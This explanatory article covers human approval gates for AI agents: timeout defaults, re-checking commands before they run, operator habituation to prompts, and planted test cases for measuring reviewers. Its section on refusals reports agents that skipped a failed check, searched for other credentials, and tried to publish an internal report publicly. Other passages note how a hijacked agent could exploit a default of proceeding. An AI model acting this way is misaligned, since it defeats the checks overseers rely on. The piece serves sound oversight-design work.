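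Temporal, whose software keeps long-running programs going through crashes, uses a shorter limit of five minutes in its example, *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*. A user asks an agent to delete all test data from a production database, which real customers depend on. If nobody answers within the limit, the software cancels the action. Developers can change the limit to hours or days, or remove it.

Whether a time limit is reasonable or reckless depends on what the agent does by default when it expires. Anyone in a meeting can easily miss a five-minute limit. This does little harm if the agent leaves the data alone, because the user can ask again. But if the agent proceeds by default, it could delete the wrong data during the meeting.

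Refusal also suits agents that run unattended. Claude Code has a mode that automatically denies any action that would otherwise require a prompt, so the agent never waits for an answer. When Anthropic's automated reviewer is in use, Claude Code also denies an action if the company's server returns no verdict on it.

Escalation helps most when the first person is away. It helps less when the request is hard to judge, since a manager may know less about six old branches than the programmer who asked for the clean-up. It also means the manager sees more prompts.

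The default also matters if an attacker has taken control of an agent. If silence means "proceed", the attacker can send a harmful request at three in the morning and wait. With a default of "refuse", keeping the operator away can only block work, which can still be harmful but doesn't let the attacker choose what happens.

### When delay does harm

Waiting and refusing are safe only while nothing is getting worse. Suppose an agent discovers at night that a company password has leaked and proposes disabling it. While the agent waits for approval, a thief could be copying customer records.

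The earlier calculation of when a prompt is worthwhile can be adapted to this case. Leaving aside the chance that the operator refuses a good action, it is better to proceed than to wait if

h × t > p × c × L

- h is the harm that each minute of delay does.
- t is the number of minutes until somebody is likely to answer.
- As before, p is the chance that the action is a mistake, c the chance that the operator would catch it, and L the loss if it goes ahead.

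Suppose nobody will answer for six hours, and each minute of delay does as much harm as losing five minutes of work. Waiting then does as much harm as losing 1,800 minutes of work. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance the agent is wrong about the leak, that the operator would catch half of such mistakes, and that disabling the password by mistake would waste 600 minutes of staff time. Waiting for a review would then save only 30 minutes on average, so the agent should disable the password without waiting.

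If the agent instead wants to delete the whole account, whose data would take 100,000 minutes to replace, waiting for a review saves 5,000 minutes on average. The agent should therefore wait, even though the emergency is the same. The best arrangement is to disable the password at once and leave the deletion until morning.

Car makers face a similar problem when a driver ignores the request to take over, since neither driving on nor switching off would be safe. According to MarkLines, an automotive information site, the United Nations' rules for automated lane-keeping systems require the car to be able to stop if the driver doesn't respond appropriately. Stopping in traffic is also dangerous, but the designers can prepare for it.

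A developer can likewise prepare a holding action, such as suspending an account or pausing a payment, for each emergency that seems likely. The developer, not the agent, should write the list of emergencies and actions. If the agent could skip the gate by declaring an emergency, a mistaken or hijacked agent could skip it at any time.

### What must still be true when the agent resumes

Time passes between the agent's request and the operator's approval, so before the software runs an action, it has to check that the operator approved that action and that the action is still appropriate.

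Temporal's example gives each request an identifier and accepts a decision only if its identifier matches the pending request's. A late approval of Monday's deletion therefore can't authorize a different deletion on Tuesday. The software also needs to preserve the details of the action. In Cloudflare's Code Mode, where an agent writes programs that call outside tools, the software records the exact method and inputs before it pauses.

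Claude Code lets users install hooks, scripts that run at set points and can change an action's input. If a hook changes the input after Anthropic's server has reviewed the action, Claude Code can deny the action. Otherwise the computer would run a command that the server hadn't reviewed.

A command can become wrong while it waits for approval, even if the command itself doesn't change. In *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues (2026) give the example of an AI planner that decides to restart a stopped conveyor belt. While the command waits for an operator to confirm it, someone pauses the line to clear a jam. The command is still correctly formed, but the belt shouldn't move now. They call this the execution gap. It is an example of a computer security problem known as "time of check to time of use",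 in which something changes after a program checks it but before the program acts on it.

Their remedy is to attach an expiry time and a list of assumptions to each command, and to check both again just before the command takes effect. In tests with software controllers, checking against a copy of the system's state always left a short interval in which a pause could go unnoticed. Depending on the set-up, the check missed pauses that came anywhere from a few milliseconds to over 100 milliseconds after the command was submitted. Only a check by the controller that held the original state eliminated this interval.

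A command can also carry a version number, so that the controller runs it only if the state still has that number. This catches a pause that someone has started and ended in the meantime, which checking only the current state would miss. But when a single version number covered the whole system, unrelated updates cancelled valid commands, in the worst case all of them. Version numbers that covered only the information a command relied on usually avoided this. For constantly changing readings, D'Agati and colleagues had to track whether the required condition still held instead of whether the reading had changed. Their system is a prototype, and it can enforce only the assumptions that someone has written down.

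Git already has a suitable check for the branch example. A developer can tell it to delete a remote branch only if the branch still ends at a particular commit (a saved change). If a colleague adds work after the operator has looked, the deletion fails.

Such a check matters more the longer the wait. Suppose there is a 1% chance each day that someone resumes work on any given branch. If the operator takes seven days to answer a request to delete six branches, there is a 34% chance that at least one has changed, compared with about 0.02% if the operator takes five minutes.

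Cloudflare's method of resuming shows why an exact record of the action isn't enough. After approval, Code Mode runs the agent's program again from the start, but takes the results of completed calls from a log. This prevents the program from sending the same email twice, for example, but a program that listed the branches before the pause will get the old list when it resumes. The developer has to add a new check immediately before the deletion, and if it fails, the operator should get a new prompt that shows what has changed.

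### After a refusal

A game brings back a failed prompt until the player gets it right. If an agent did the same with a refused request, it could eventually get an approval by chance. Suppose an operator has a 10% chance of approving a bad action each time it appears. If each decision is independent, the chance of at least one approval over three requests is 27%. In practice, an operator might remember the earlier refusals and be more careful, or might give in to make the prompts stop.

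A refusal that includes a reason helps the agent do something more useful than ask again. If the user just says "no" to deleting the remote branches, the agent might try a different pattern that matches some of the same ones, whereas "local branches only" lets it propose the deletion the user wanted.

In auto mode, where a classifier replaces most prompts, the agent also learns why it can't go ahead. In the design Anthropic described in March 2026, each denial comes with an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. In most sessions, the current version gives the name of the rule the action broke, such as "Data Exfiltration", instead of a written explanation.

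The instruction matters because agents sometimes respond to an obstacle by trying something more dangerous. In one incident at Anthropic, a command to release software failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. In another, an agent that couldn't log in began searching for other credentials. A third agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. These agents had run into technical errors, but an agent could respond to a refusal in the same way.

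This is also a reason for auto mode to return to ordinary prompts after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. The first limit catches an agent stuck on one obstacle, and the second can catch one that mixes forbidden attempts with permitted work. Users can't change either limit, but approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on.

Random errors by the classifier would rarely trigger these limits. At the 0.4% rate of wrong blocks in Anthropic's March tests, it would take about 5,000 harmless actions to produce 20 wrong blocks. But errors tend to come in groups. According to Anthropic, repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. For example, if it has no information that a storage server belongs to the user's company, it might block every upload to that server. A person can easily confirm who owns the server, but after three mistaken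 blocks, the user may assume that the fourth is mistaken too.

When an agent runs unattended, nobody is there to answer a prompt. In the March design, reaching either limit ended the run. By November, Anthropic had changed this so that the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. One misunderstood step no longer ends a long overnight job, but an agent that keeps attempting something harmful can also continue, and preventing harm then depends on the classifier blocking each attempt.

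The March classifier missed 17% of real overeager actions. If each new attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of ten would get through would be 84%. The true figure is probably much lower, because a classifier is likely to judge similar commands the same way, and Anthropic has since improved this one. A limit on attempts is still useful, because repeated attempts can raise the chance that one gets through even when each denial is usually correct.

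A refusal also has to last. If a user tells Claude Code "don't push" or "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier blocks matching actions until the user lifts the restriction, and the agent can't lift it by deciding that the review has happened. But the classifier finds the restriction by rereading the conversation before each decision, and in a long session the software may shorten the conversation and drop the message that stated the restriction. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that must stay forbidden, because the software stores the rule separately from the conversation.

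## What repetition does to the response

People respond to a prompt differently once they have seen it many times, while a deny rule works the same way every time. In a game the change usually helps, because players practise through repetition.

### Learning the buttons by heart

Shamus Young, in The Escapist's *Everyone's Favorite Crutch*, calls a QTE a memory test first and a reflex test second, because players have to remember where each symbol is on the controller. Someone who knows the PlayStation reaches for the top button on seeing a triangle, while a newcomer has to look down to find it and runs out of time. Young thinks this is a poor reason to hold up newcomers, who would learn the buttons anyway.

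Small differences in skill add up over a long sequence. In Young's example, a player who hits each prompt 98% of the time has an 85% chance of getting through eight in a row, while a player who hits 88% has just over a one-in-three chance. A little practice can therefore more than double a player's chance of finishing the scene.

The same arithmetic applies to an operator who faces eight bad proposals over several months, but at a gate, repetition tends to lower the catch rate. If it slips from 98% to 88%, the chance of stopping all eight falls from 85% to about 36%.

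Bowers, Pinder and colleagues (2020) describe interface habits as fast, automatic responses to stable cues, and note that design guidelines often assume these habits are beneficial. They are beneficial in a QTE, because the triangle button never moves and a replayed scene usually needs the same input. An approval gate also shows the operator a stable cue, the same box with the same buttons, but the right answer can change.

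If 99 out of 100 proposals are acceptable, an operator who approves them all without reading is right 99% of the time and finishes sooner. With practice, the operator learns to approve, because the agent then carries on and usually nothing bad happens. Even after a wrong approval, the operator may not hear about the damage for weeks.

### How quickly people stop noticing

The 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested people only after many dialogs, so it couldn't show how much of their inattention came from repetition. In 2014, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues repeated the experiment and added shorter runs (*Harder to Ignore?*). Bravo-Lillo's doctoral thesis, *Improving Computer Security Dialogs* (2014), has the detailed counts.

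The 2,567 people who finished had agreed to spend ten minutes dismissing as many pop-up windows as they could. As in 2013, only the "yes" button worked until the window's status line changed to an instruction to press "no" and finish early. The instruction first appeared after one, three or 20 windows, or after 150 seconds. The researchers recorded how many people pressed "no" that first time. They tested six designs at each of the four levels of repetition, with roughly 100 people in each group.

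| Design | Noticed after 1 window | After 3 | After 20 | After 150 seconds | Median time for the 20th window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 47% | 40% | 21% | 7% | 1.2 seconds |
| Colour | 51% | 46% | 14% | 12% | 1.0 second |
| Highlight and delay | 83% | 80% | 60% | 44% | 6.8 seconds |
| Gradual reveal | 77% | 79% | 55% | 56% | 7.0 seconds |
| Swipe | 58% | 54% | 55% | 59% | 3.9 seconds |
| Type | 71% | 76% | 87% | 87% | 12.9 seconds |

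With the plain window, the share of people who noticed the instruction fell by more than half after 20 windows. After 150 seconds, when the typical person had dismissed 192 windows, it had fallen to a seventh of its starting level. The "three-fold decrease" in the published abstract matches the fall in the odds of noticing after 20 windows, from 0.89 to 0.27. But more than half of the people missed the instruction even after a single window, so repetition wasn't the only cause of inattention.

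Colour worked no better than the plain window. At every level of repetition, more people noticed with the delay and the gradual reveal than with the plain window, but the share who noticed still fell by more than 20 percentage points between the first window and the 20th.

Only Swipe and Type, the retyping design, showed no decline. Both made people interact with the status line before they could press "yes". The results may make both designs look better than they are. Only 58% of people noticed the instruction after one Swipe window, so it had less room to fall. Bravo-Lillo suggests that people noticed more with Type over time because retyping was so tedious that they became keener to finish early.

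### A second test of Swipe

In *Replication*, Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019) reran the experiment with the original software, using only the plain and Swipe designs. Swipe still worked better, but it no longer withstood repetition. Between the first window and the 20th, the share of participants who noticed fell from 55% to 37% with Swipe and from 28% to 15% with the plain design.

One possible reason is that a swipe is the same movement every time. In the 2014 experiment, the median time to answer a Swipe window fell from 39 seconds on the first to 3.9 seconds on the 20th, mostly because people had learned the gesture. Like a QTE input, a gesture can become automatic. Type requires different keystrokes whenever the text changes, so people can't give the whole response from memory. That may make Type more resistant to the effects of repetition, but Busse and colleagues didn't test this.

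They also ran a version with 1,236 people in which mistakes could cost money. The windows now stood in front of short messages, and people had to accept those signed by the University of Bonn and refuse those signed "Unknown". Some people earned 2.5 or 10 cents for each correct acceptance, up to 50 cents, and lost the whole bonus if they accepted an "Unknown" message. (The researchers later offered everyone the full bonus.)

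The bonus lowered the rate of wrong acceptances by 12 to 14 percentage points. With the plain design, the rate was about 16 points higher among people who had started with 20 acceptable messages than among those who had started with one. Swipe cancelled nearly all of that increase, which it did not do in the direct repeat of the experiment, so the evidence on Swipe is mixed.

All of these experiments fit the repetition into a few minutes, and they mostly measured whether people noticed an instruction or a name, not whether they judged an action well.

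### Habits that carry over to new prompts

People can also respond out of habit to a warning they have never seen. For *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), Vance, Eargle and colleagues hired 600 people to sort pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs. After each picture, a small box showed their score, and they had to click "continue". Most participants once saw a simulated Firefox security warning in place of the score box. Half of them saw it after the first picture, before any score box, and the rest saw it after the fifteenth, after dismissing 14 score boxes.

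The researchers used four warnings. A request for the user's location looked almost the same as the score box, and a request to install a browser extension looked fairly similar. The other two, about saving a program and opening a spreadsheet that could run code, looked quite different.

Among people who had dismissed the score boxes, about 46% allowed access to their location, compared with about 25% of those who hadn't. For the extension, the share rose from about 25% to 39%, although the evidence for that increase is weaker. Responses to the two dissimilar warnings didn't change significantly.

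To check whether people were getting tired, the researchers showed another 120 participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning. People dismissed the duck no faster after the fifteenth picture than after the first, so tiredness doesn't seem to explain the result. The researchers acknowledge that people may have learned where to click. The four warnings also concerned different risks, so their appearance may not be the only reason for the difference.

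At a gate, harmless prompts can therefore train an operator to approve dangerous ones. If requests to run a spelling checker and to delete remote branches appear in the same box, every approval of the spelling checker is practice for approving the deletion. Some of the training may also come from other software. An analysis cited by Vance and colleagues found that Android users received an average of 26 notifications a day, so an operator may already have the habit when an agent shows its first prompt.

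### Reading a 93% approval rate

Coding agents seem likely to produce the same habit. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity have named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

The 93% approval rate that Anthropic reported for Claude Code is compatible with careless or careful users, and how much it reveals depends on how many of the proposals were bad. The overall approval rate, A, is

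A = (1 − b) × g + b × u

- b is the share of proposals that are bad.
- g is the legitimate approval rate, the share of acceptable proposals that people approve.
- u is the unsafe approval rate, the share of bad proposals that people approve.

Suppose that 1% of proposals are bad. An operator who refuses every bad proposal and approves 93.9% of the good ones has an overall approval rate of 93%. An operator who approves every bad proposal and 92.9% of the good ones has the same overall rate, but is useless as a safeguard. We therefore can't tell from the overall rate whether an operator is stopping bad proposals.

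A high approval rate would be more informative if bad proposals were common. If 20% were bad, an operator who refused them all could approve at most 80% of all proposals. At an approval rate of 93%, the operator would have approved at least 65% of the bad ones.

Anthropic didn't report what share of the proposals were bad, but its test set of real overeager actions suggests that bad proposals were uncommon. The set contained only 52 cases because an agent had to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone had to record it. Anthropic took the cases from actions that employees had refused or that someone had flagged later, so the set leaves out dangers that nobody noticed.

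The 7% of prompts that users didn't accept don't measure how many dangers users caught, either. Someone may refuse a harmless command because they have changed their mind or prefer another method.

Anthropic's August experiment is better evidence of habituation, because the researchers knew which command was dangerous and found that testers refused it less often later in a session. A company that tracked only overall approvals could easily have missed that decline.

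### What programmers say about their own approvals

Salerno and colleagues asked software practitioners whether their habits had changed. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. Both figures are probably underestimates, since people may not notice or admit that they have stopped reading. But 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, and 22.4% refused to give blanket approval because they preferred to decide each time.

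The interviews, conducted between June and August 2026, suggest how the change happens. One person worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking similar: "So after that, I stopped caring." Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. A third read each request and found it exhausting. Deadlines also mattered. One interviewee with three hours to deliver some work said they wouldn't read anything and would just test the result and ship it.

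Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. Some permission systems learn from a user's past decisions to predict what the user would allow. If a tired user has approved 40 requests without reading them, such a system could learn to approve the next 40 automatically. The user would see fewer prompts, but the system would be following a pattern that came from inattention.

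### Several months of code review

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for habituation in real work over a longer period. Programmers often review an agent's code as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that someone examines before adding it to a project. The study covered 11,429 reviews over about seven months by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents.

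When the reviews were divided into ten groups by the reviewer's experience at the time, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the group with the least experience to 42.4% in the group with the most. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The pull requests didn't get smaller. In the same projects, the approval rate for code written by people fell over the same months, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient about everything.

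Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most tended to cut back most on comments. They argue that reviewers who had simply gained justified trust in the agents would have approved more code but inspected it just as closely.

But the number of comments is an imperfect measure of how carefully reviewers inspect code. Reviewers often comment because they have found a problem, so better code would lead to both more approvals and fewer comments. All the main agents in the study received updates during the period, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality. They acknowledge that the agents may have improved.

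The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. This includes time spent waiting in a queue, and the researchers suspect that backlogs had grown, so the increase probably doesn't mean that people were reading more carefully.

### Fewer prompts

The experiments support asking less often. With the plain window, 40% of people noticed the instruction after three windows and 21% after 20. Turan's simulation also supports reserving a reviewer's limited attention for riskier actions.

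Fewer prompts may also stop people from turning the gate off. Zhong and colleagues found that some users switch to a mode that allows everything, accepting the risk so they can get their work done without answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

Removing harmless prompts also changes what the operator learns. If an agent makes 1,000 proposals and ten are bad, approving is right for 99% of the prompts. If a filter removes 900 of the good proposals, approving is right for only 90% of the rest, so an operator who approves by reflex will be wrong on a larger share of prompts. Busse and colleagues' bonus experiment fits this idea, because the people who saw the most acceptable messages at the start also saw the smallest share of bad ones later. But the experiment can't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of rarity.

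Showing people only a few prompts doesn't guarantee that they'll pay attention. Most people missed the instruction after a single plain window, and people can pick up the habit of clicking from other programs.

### Prompts that change their appearance

Another approach is to vary the prompt so that it keeps attracting attention. The brain responds less strongly to something it has seen repeatedly, an effect called repetition suppression. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) studied this effect with brain scans. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) tested warnings that kept changing their appearance. Both brain scans and mouse movements showed less habituation to these than to ordinary warnings.

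The novelty of changing warnings also wears off, but slowly. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, found that changing warnings kept their advantage throughout a five-day experiment. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning out security warnings*, followed people for three weeks as they installed apps on their own mobile devices and saw privacy permission warnings. People heeded the warnings less over time, even when the appearance changed. But the decline was much slower with changing warnings, and people still heeded them at a high rate after three weeks.

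Novelty therefore wears off, but slowly enough for the changes to stay useful for at least a few weeks. An operator might use the same agent for years, and these studies can't show whether the advantage would last that long.

Varying the colour or layout of every prompt at a gate may make the operator look again, but it gives no information about the action. If the branch names move around the screen, the operator also has to spend time finding them.

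It may be better to keep routine prompts consistent and use a clearly different design for irreversible actions. The Batman experiment supports this, since the habit didn't noticeably carry over to warnings that looked different. The special design would have to stay rare, because people who saw the coloured status line 20 times in a row noticed its change no more often than people who saw the plain one. The software would also have to recognise which actions are irreversible, or it would show a dangerous command in a routine prompt.

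### Forced interaction

In these experiments, making the operator interact with the important information best counters the effects of repetition, at least when the response depends on the text. Typing is too slow for routine commands, and reserving it for a few dangerous actions also gives the operator less chance to get used to it.

Typed confirmation works only if the text varies. An operator who always types "delete" is practising a fixed sequence of keys, much like a player who has memorised a QTE. Typing the names of the branches to be deleted requires a different response each time. It still doesn't prove that the operator has thought about whether to delete them, since some people typed the misspelled name "Miicr0s0ft" and installed the software anyway.

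### Rotating the reviewers

Yu and colleagues recommend limiting how many of an agent's pull requests any one person reviews, and suggest that a second person look at long unbroken runs of approvals. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes moving people between tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI. It also recommends removing productivity targets that discourage careful review, which might have helped the interviewee with the three-hour deadline. None of this work tested whether rotation helps people catch more bad actions.

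Some indirect evidence supports rotation. In the five-day experiment by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, people's attention to warnings recovered at least partly between workdays, so a break from the prompts may help. But moving an operator to another agent with similar prompts may not count as a break. In Yu and colleagues' data, when people reviewed code from several agents, their approval rates for Copilot, Devin and Codex rose by 8.7 to 9.8 percentage points. The samples were small, but the similar increases suggest that reviewers may carry their habits from one agent to another.

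Anthropic's August figures give a rough idea of how much rotating operators might help. In the earlier example of a session with 100 prompts, fatigue cut the operator's average catch rate from 17% to 11%. If a second operator took over after 50 prompts and started fresh, the average would stay at 17%. Rotation would then stop six more of every 100 bad actions, but 83 would still get through. The new operator would also need to know what the user had asked for and what the agent had already done, and might otherwise catch fewer bad actions than the tired one.

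## Testing whether operators catch bad actions

A company that rotates its operators or redesigns its prompts needs to check whether the operators now catch more bad actions. A game can score every button press because its designer chose the right one in advance, but an approval gate usually has no preset answer to compare with the operator's decision.

A planted test case is a prompt whose right answer the tester knows in advance, mixed in with real prompts to measure whether the operator is checking them. Planted cases make a small share of the gate's prompts as easy to score as a QTE. In the branch example, the software might occasionally show a request to delete a branch that the user had asked to keep, and record whether the operator rejects it. If the operator approves, the software has to block the command so that the branch isn't deleted.

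Anthropic's August experiment used planted cases, but the participants were paid testers rather than people doing their own work. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, has planted failures in agents' work to measure what Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated reviewers miss. No company has published a comparable test of the people who review what the automated reviewers pass on. The paper proposes counting the planted flaws that neither the software nor a person catches. By that measure, about 10% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment would have got past both the classifier and the testers.

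### False weapons in real luggage

Airports have used planted cases for at least two decades, in a system called threat image projection (TIP). An X-ray machine adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the picture of a passenger's bag. If the security screener suspects a prohibited item and presses a button, a message immediately shows whether it was a test. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the false image; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further. A message also appears if the screener doesn't detect the false image within a set time (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*).

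*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed four years of results from a European airport, covering 1.2 million tests of 728 screeners. The machines added false threat images to 2.9% of bags, and the screeners knew the system was monitoring them.

A screener's score depends partly on luck, because some images are much harder than others. In the earlier years, reaching a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people, took about 100 tests per screener. That is enough for comparing groups, but for decisions about individuals, such as compulsory retraining, the researchers recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 tests on average.

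By the last six months, reaching 0.8 took 324 tests, and 82% of screeners had seen fewer. Average scores had risen so high that the tests no longer separated good screeners from very good ones. The screeners may have improved, or they may have come to recognise the images, since the airport was replacing as few as 10% of the images each year.

The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners found 79% of the items in the 1,184 tests that the researchers analysed. Screeners who did better on the false images also did better on the real items, but overall they found a larger share of the false images. Planted cases at an approval gate may likewise be better for comparing two prompt designs, or this month with last month, than for estimating how many real dangers operators catch.

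### Sensitivity

The airport's system recorded only whether screeners caught the false images, so a screener who rejected every bag would have had a perfect score. Likewise, an operator who refuses every action would catch every planted unsafe one. A fair test therefore also needs acceptable actions, and a score that combines how often the operator refuses unsafe actions with how often they approve acceptable ones.

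Psychologists use a measure called sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime". For an approval gate, it is

d′ = z(legitimate approval rate) − z(unsafe approval rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. An operator who approves 84% of acceptable actions and 16% of unsafe ones has a d′ of about 2, while one who approves both at the same rate has a d′ of 0.

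The formula assumes that every action looks suspicious to some degree and that unsafe actions look more suspicious on average, though the two groups overlap. It also assumes that the operator refuses any action above a certain level of suspicion. Lowering that level makes the operator refuse more of both safe and unsafe actions but doesn't change d′, which rises only when the operator gets better at telling the two apart.

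In Hossain and colleagues' four-screen experiment, d′ was 1.26 for the conventional prompt and 1.77 for the consequence screen. The table also applies the same approval rates to a hypothetical agent that makes 1,000 proposals, of which only ten are unsafe.

| Screen | d′ | Unsafe actions approved, out of 10 | Acceptable actions refused, out of 990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 1.26 | 5.5 | 82 |
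| Exact action | 1.45 | 4.3 | 99 |
| Chronological log | 1.60 | 3.2 | 124 |
| Consequence screen | 1.77 | 2.4 | 140 |

People who saw the consequence screen were better at telling unsafe actions from acceptable ones, but they were also more cautious. If people who saw the conventional prompt had been equally cautious but no better at telling the actions apart, they would have approved about 33% of unsafe actions instead of 55%, and only 79% of acceptable ones. Caution alone could therefore account for more than half of the drop in unsafe approvals from 55% to 24%.

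The 0.52 improvement in d′ between the two screens is also uncertain, because its margin of error would be about 0.54 even if every decision were independent.

With either screen, only about one in 20 refusals would stop an unsafe action. Operators who later learned which refusals were right would find that most had stopped harmless work, and they might become more willing to approve actions.

### When bad actions are rare

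The figures for 1,000 proposals are probably too optimistic because the approval rates came from an experiment in which half of the actions were unsafe. People miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original demonstration by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people searched pictures for a target. They missed 7% of targets when 50% of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

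Researchers have found that experts such as radiologists and airport screeners also miss rare targets, and *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found the same effect in people who label data for AI systems. When targets are rare, people also raise fewer false alarms and decide sooner that nothing is there, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

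*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed stronger evidence before reporting one and so were much less willing to do so, but rarity had no consistent effect on d′, a measure of how well they could tell targets from non-targets. Small studies reported the largest shifts in willingness to report, so the published results may exaggerate the effect.

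At an approval gate, the same shift would make operators more willing to approve actions. If operators with the consequence screen kept their d′ of 1.77 but refused only 2% of acceptable actions, they would approve 61% of unsafe ones, more than the 55% measured with the conventional prompt.

Even when 99% of actions are fine, whether operators should lean towards approval depends on how much time each kind of mistake wastes. In the earlier example, a bad deletion took 1,000 minutes to repair and a wrong refusal wasted ten. If an action has a 1% chance of being bad, approving it unread loses 10 minutes on average and refusing it unread loses 9.9, so the operator has no reason to lean either way before looking at the evidence. Over 1,000 proposals, operators using the consequence screen would lose about 3,800 minutes to mistakes if they approved at the rates in the experiment. If they had shifted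 towards approval, they would lose about 6,300, roughly the same as with the conventional prompt at its original rates.

All of this assumes that approval decisions resemble visual search, but finding a knife in a picture is different from working out whether a user wanted to delete a branch. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk if violations are rare, and recommend that future studies vary the frequency of violations.

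### Whether planted cases make people more alert

Researchers have had trouble getting people to notice rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was adding short periods in which targets were common and people learned whether each answer was right, but this also increased false alarms.

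*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) spread planted cases through the whole task, as TIP does. Students looked for a T among shapes resembling an L, and a T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary displays. Adding 50 planted displays, each with a T and a message showing where it was, helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. False alarms stayed below 2.2%, but few were likely in such an easy task.

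The benefit did not carry over to a different target. When people looked for both T and O but every planted case contained the same letter, they got better at finding only that letter. Eye tracking in a later experiment showed that this happened because people looked first at shapes resembling the letter most common in the planted cases. An operator whose tests are all dangerous deletions might likewise get better at noticing deletions but not data leaks.

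The benefit may also depend on planting many cases. Tests made up one in six displays in Becker and colleagues' first experiment and one in four in the later ones, compared with 1% to 4% of bags in airports. They cite research in which detection improved at airports that had adopted TIP, so lower rates may help too. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve cancer detection over having two people check each image.

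A second reviewer doesn't always help, either. In one of the data-labelling experiments, where only 10% of the items were targets, people working alone missed more than half of the targets. Combining more people's judgements didn't reduce the misses, because most of the group usually missed a given target. Requiring every reviewer to approve would avoid that problem but would also refuse more acceptable actions.

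Caruso and colleagues found that rarity had a larger effect in experiments that gave people feedback after every trial on whether they were right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that nothing was there. Software that congratulated an operator on every harmless approval could similarly strengthen the habit of approving. In Becker and colleagues' experiments, planted cases helped even without feedback, and any feedback people received was only on those cases. Showing operators the planted cases they missed seems better than giving feedback on every approval.

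### How many cases a test needs

An operator who catches ten planted cases out of ten may still miss many real ones. If someone's true miss rate is m, the chance of catching n cases in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect score at 95% confidence:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Planted cases, all caught | Highest miss rate still plausible |
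|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

It takes far fewer cases to discover that a gate works badly. If an operator approves five of the first ten planted dangerous actions, their true miss rate is almost certainly above 20%.

An operator who answers 100 prompts a day, two of them planted, would take about six working weeks to see 59 planted prompts. If the planted share stayed at 2%, an operator who answers ten prompts a day would need more than a working year. Asking for approval less often therefore makes operators' attention harder to measure, even though it helps preserve it.

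A company can avoid this problem by measuring a whole team. Anthropic's testers each saw only one dangerous command, but their combined answers showed how the catch rate fell during a session. Pooled results show whether the gate works, but not which operators need help. The calculation also assumes that the planted cases are as hard to catch as real dangers. If they are easier, even 299 correct answers without a miss won't establish that operators miss only 1% of real dangers.

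*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends tracking the catch rate over time and comparing how often operators overrule a machine with how often the machine is known to be wrong. An operator who never overrules a machine that sometimes makes mistakes isn't reviewing its work. Comparing the two rates can expose a careless operator without planted cases, but only if somebody has measured the machine's error rate.

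### Operators who feel sure

Operators' confidence can be misleading, though asking about it would take less work than planting cases. With the usual record of the agent's steps, people in the small experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues were more confident when they accepted a right answer (5.1 out of 7 on average) than when they accepted a wrong one (3.6). With the screen of ticks and crosses, the averages were 4.7 and 4.8, so lower confidence was no longer a sign of a mistake.

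Interviews and comments from the same research suggest why people were falsely confident. Those who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. Many checked the parts where a mistake would be obvious, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. In an earlier round, people used an agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer.

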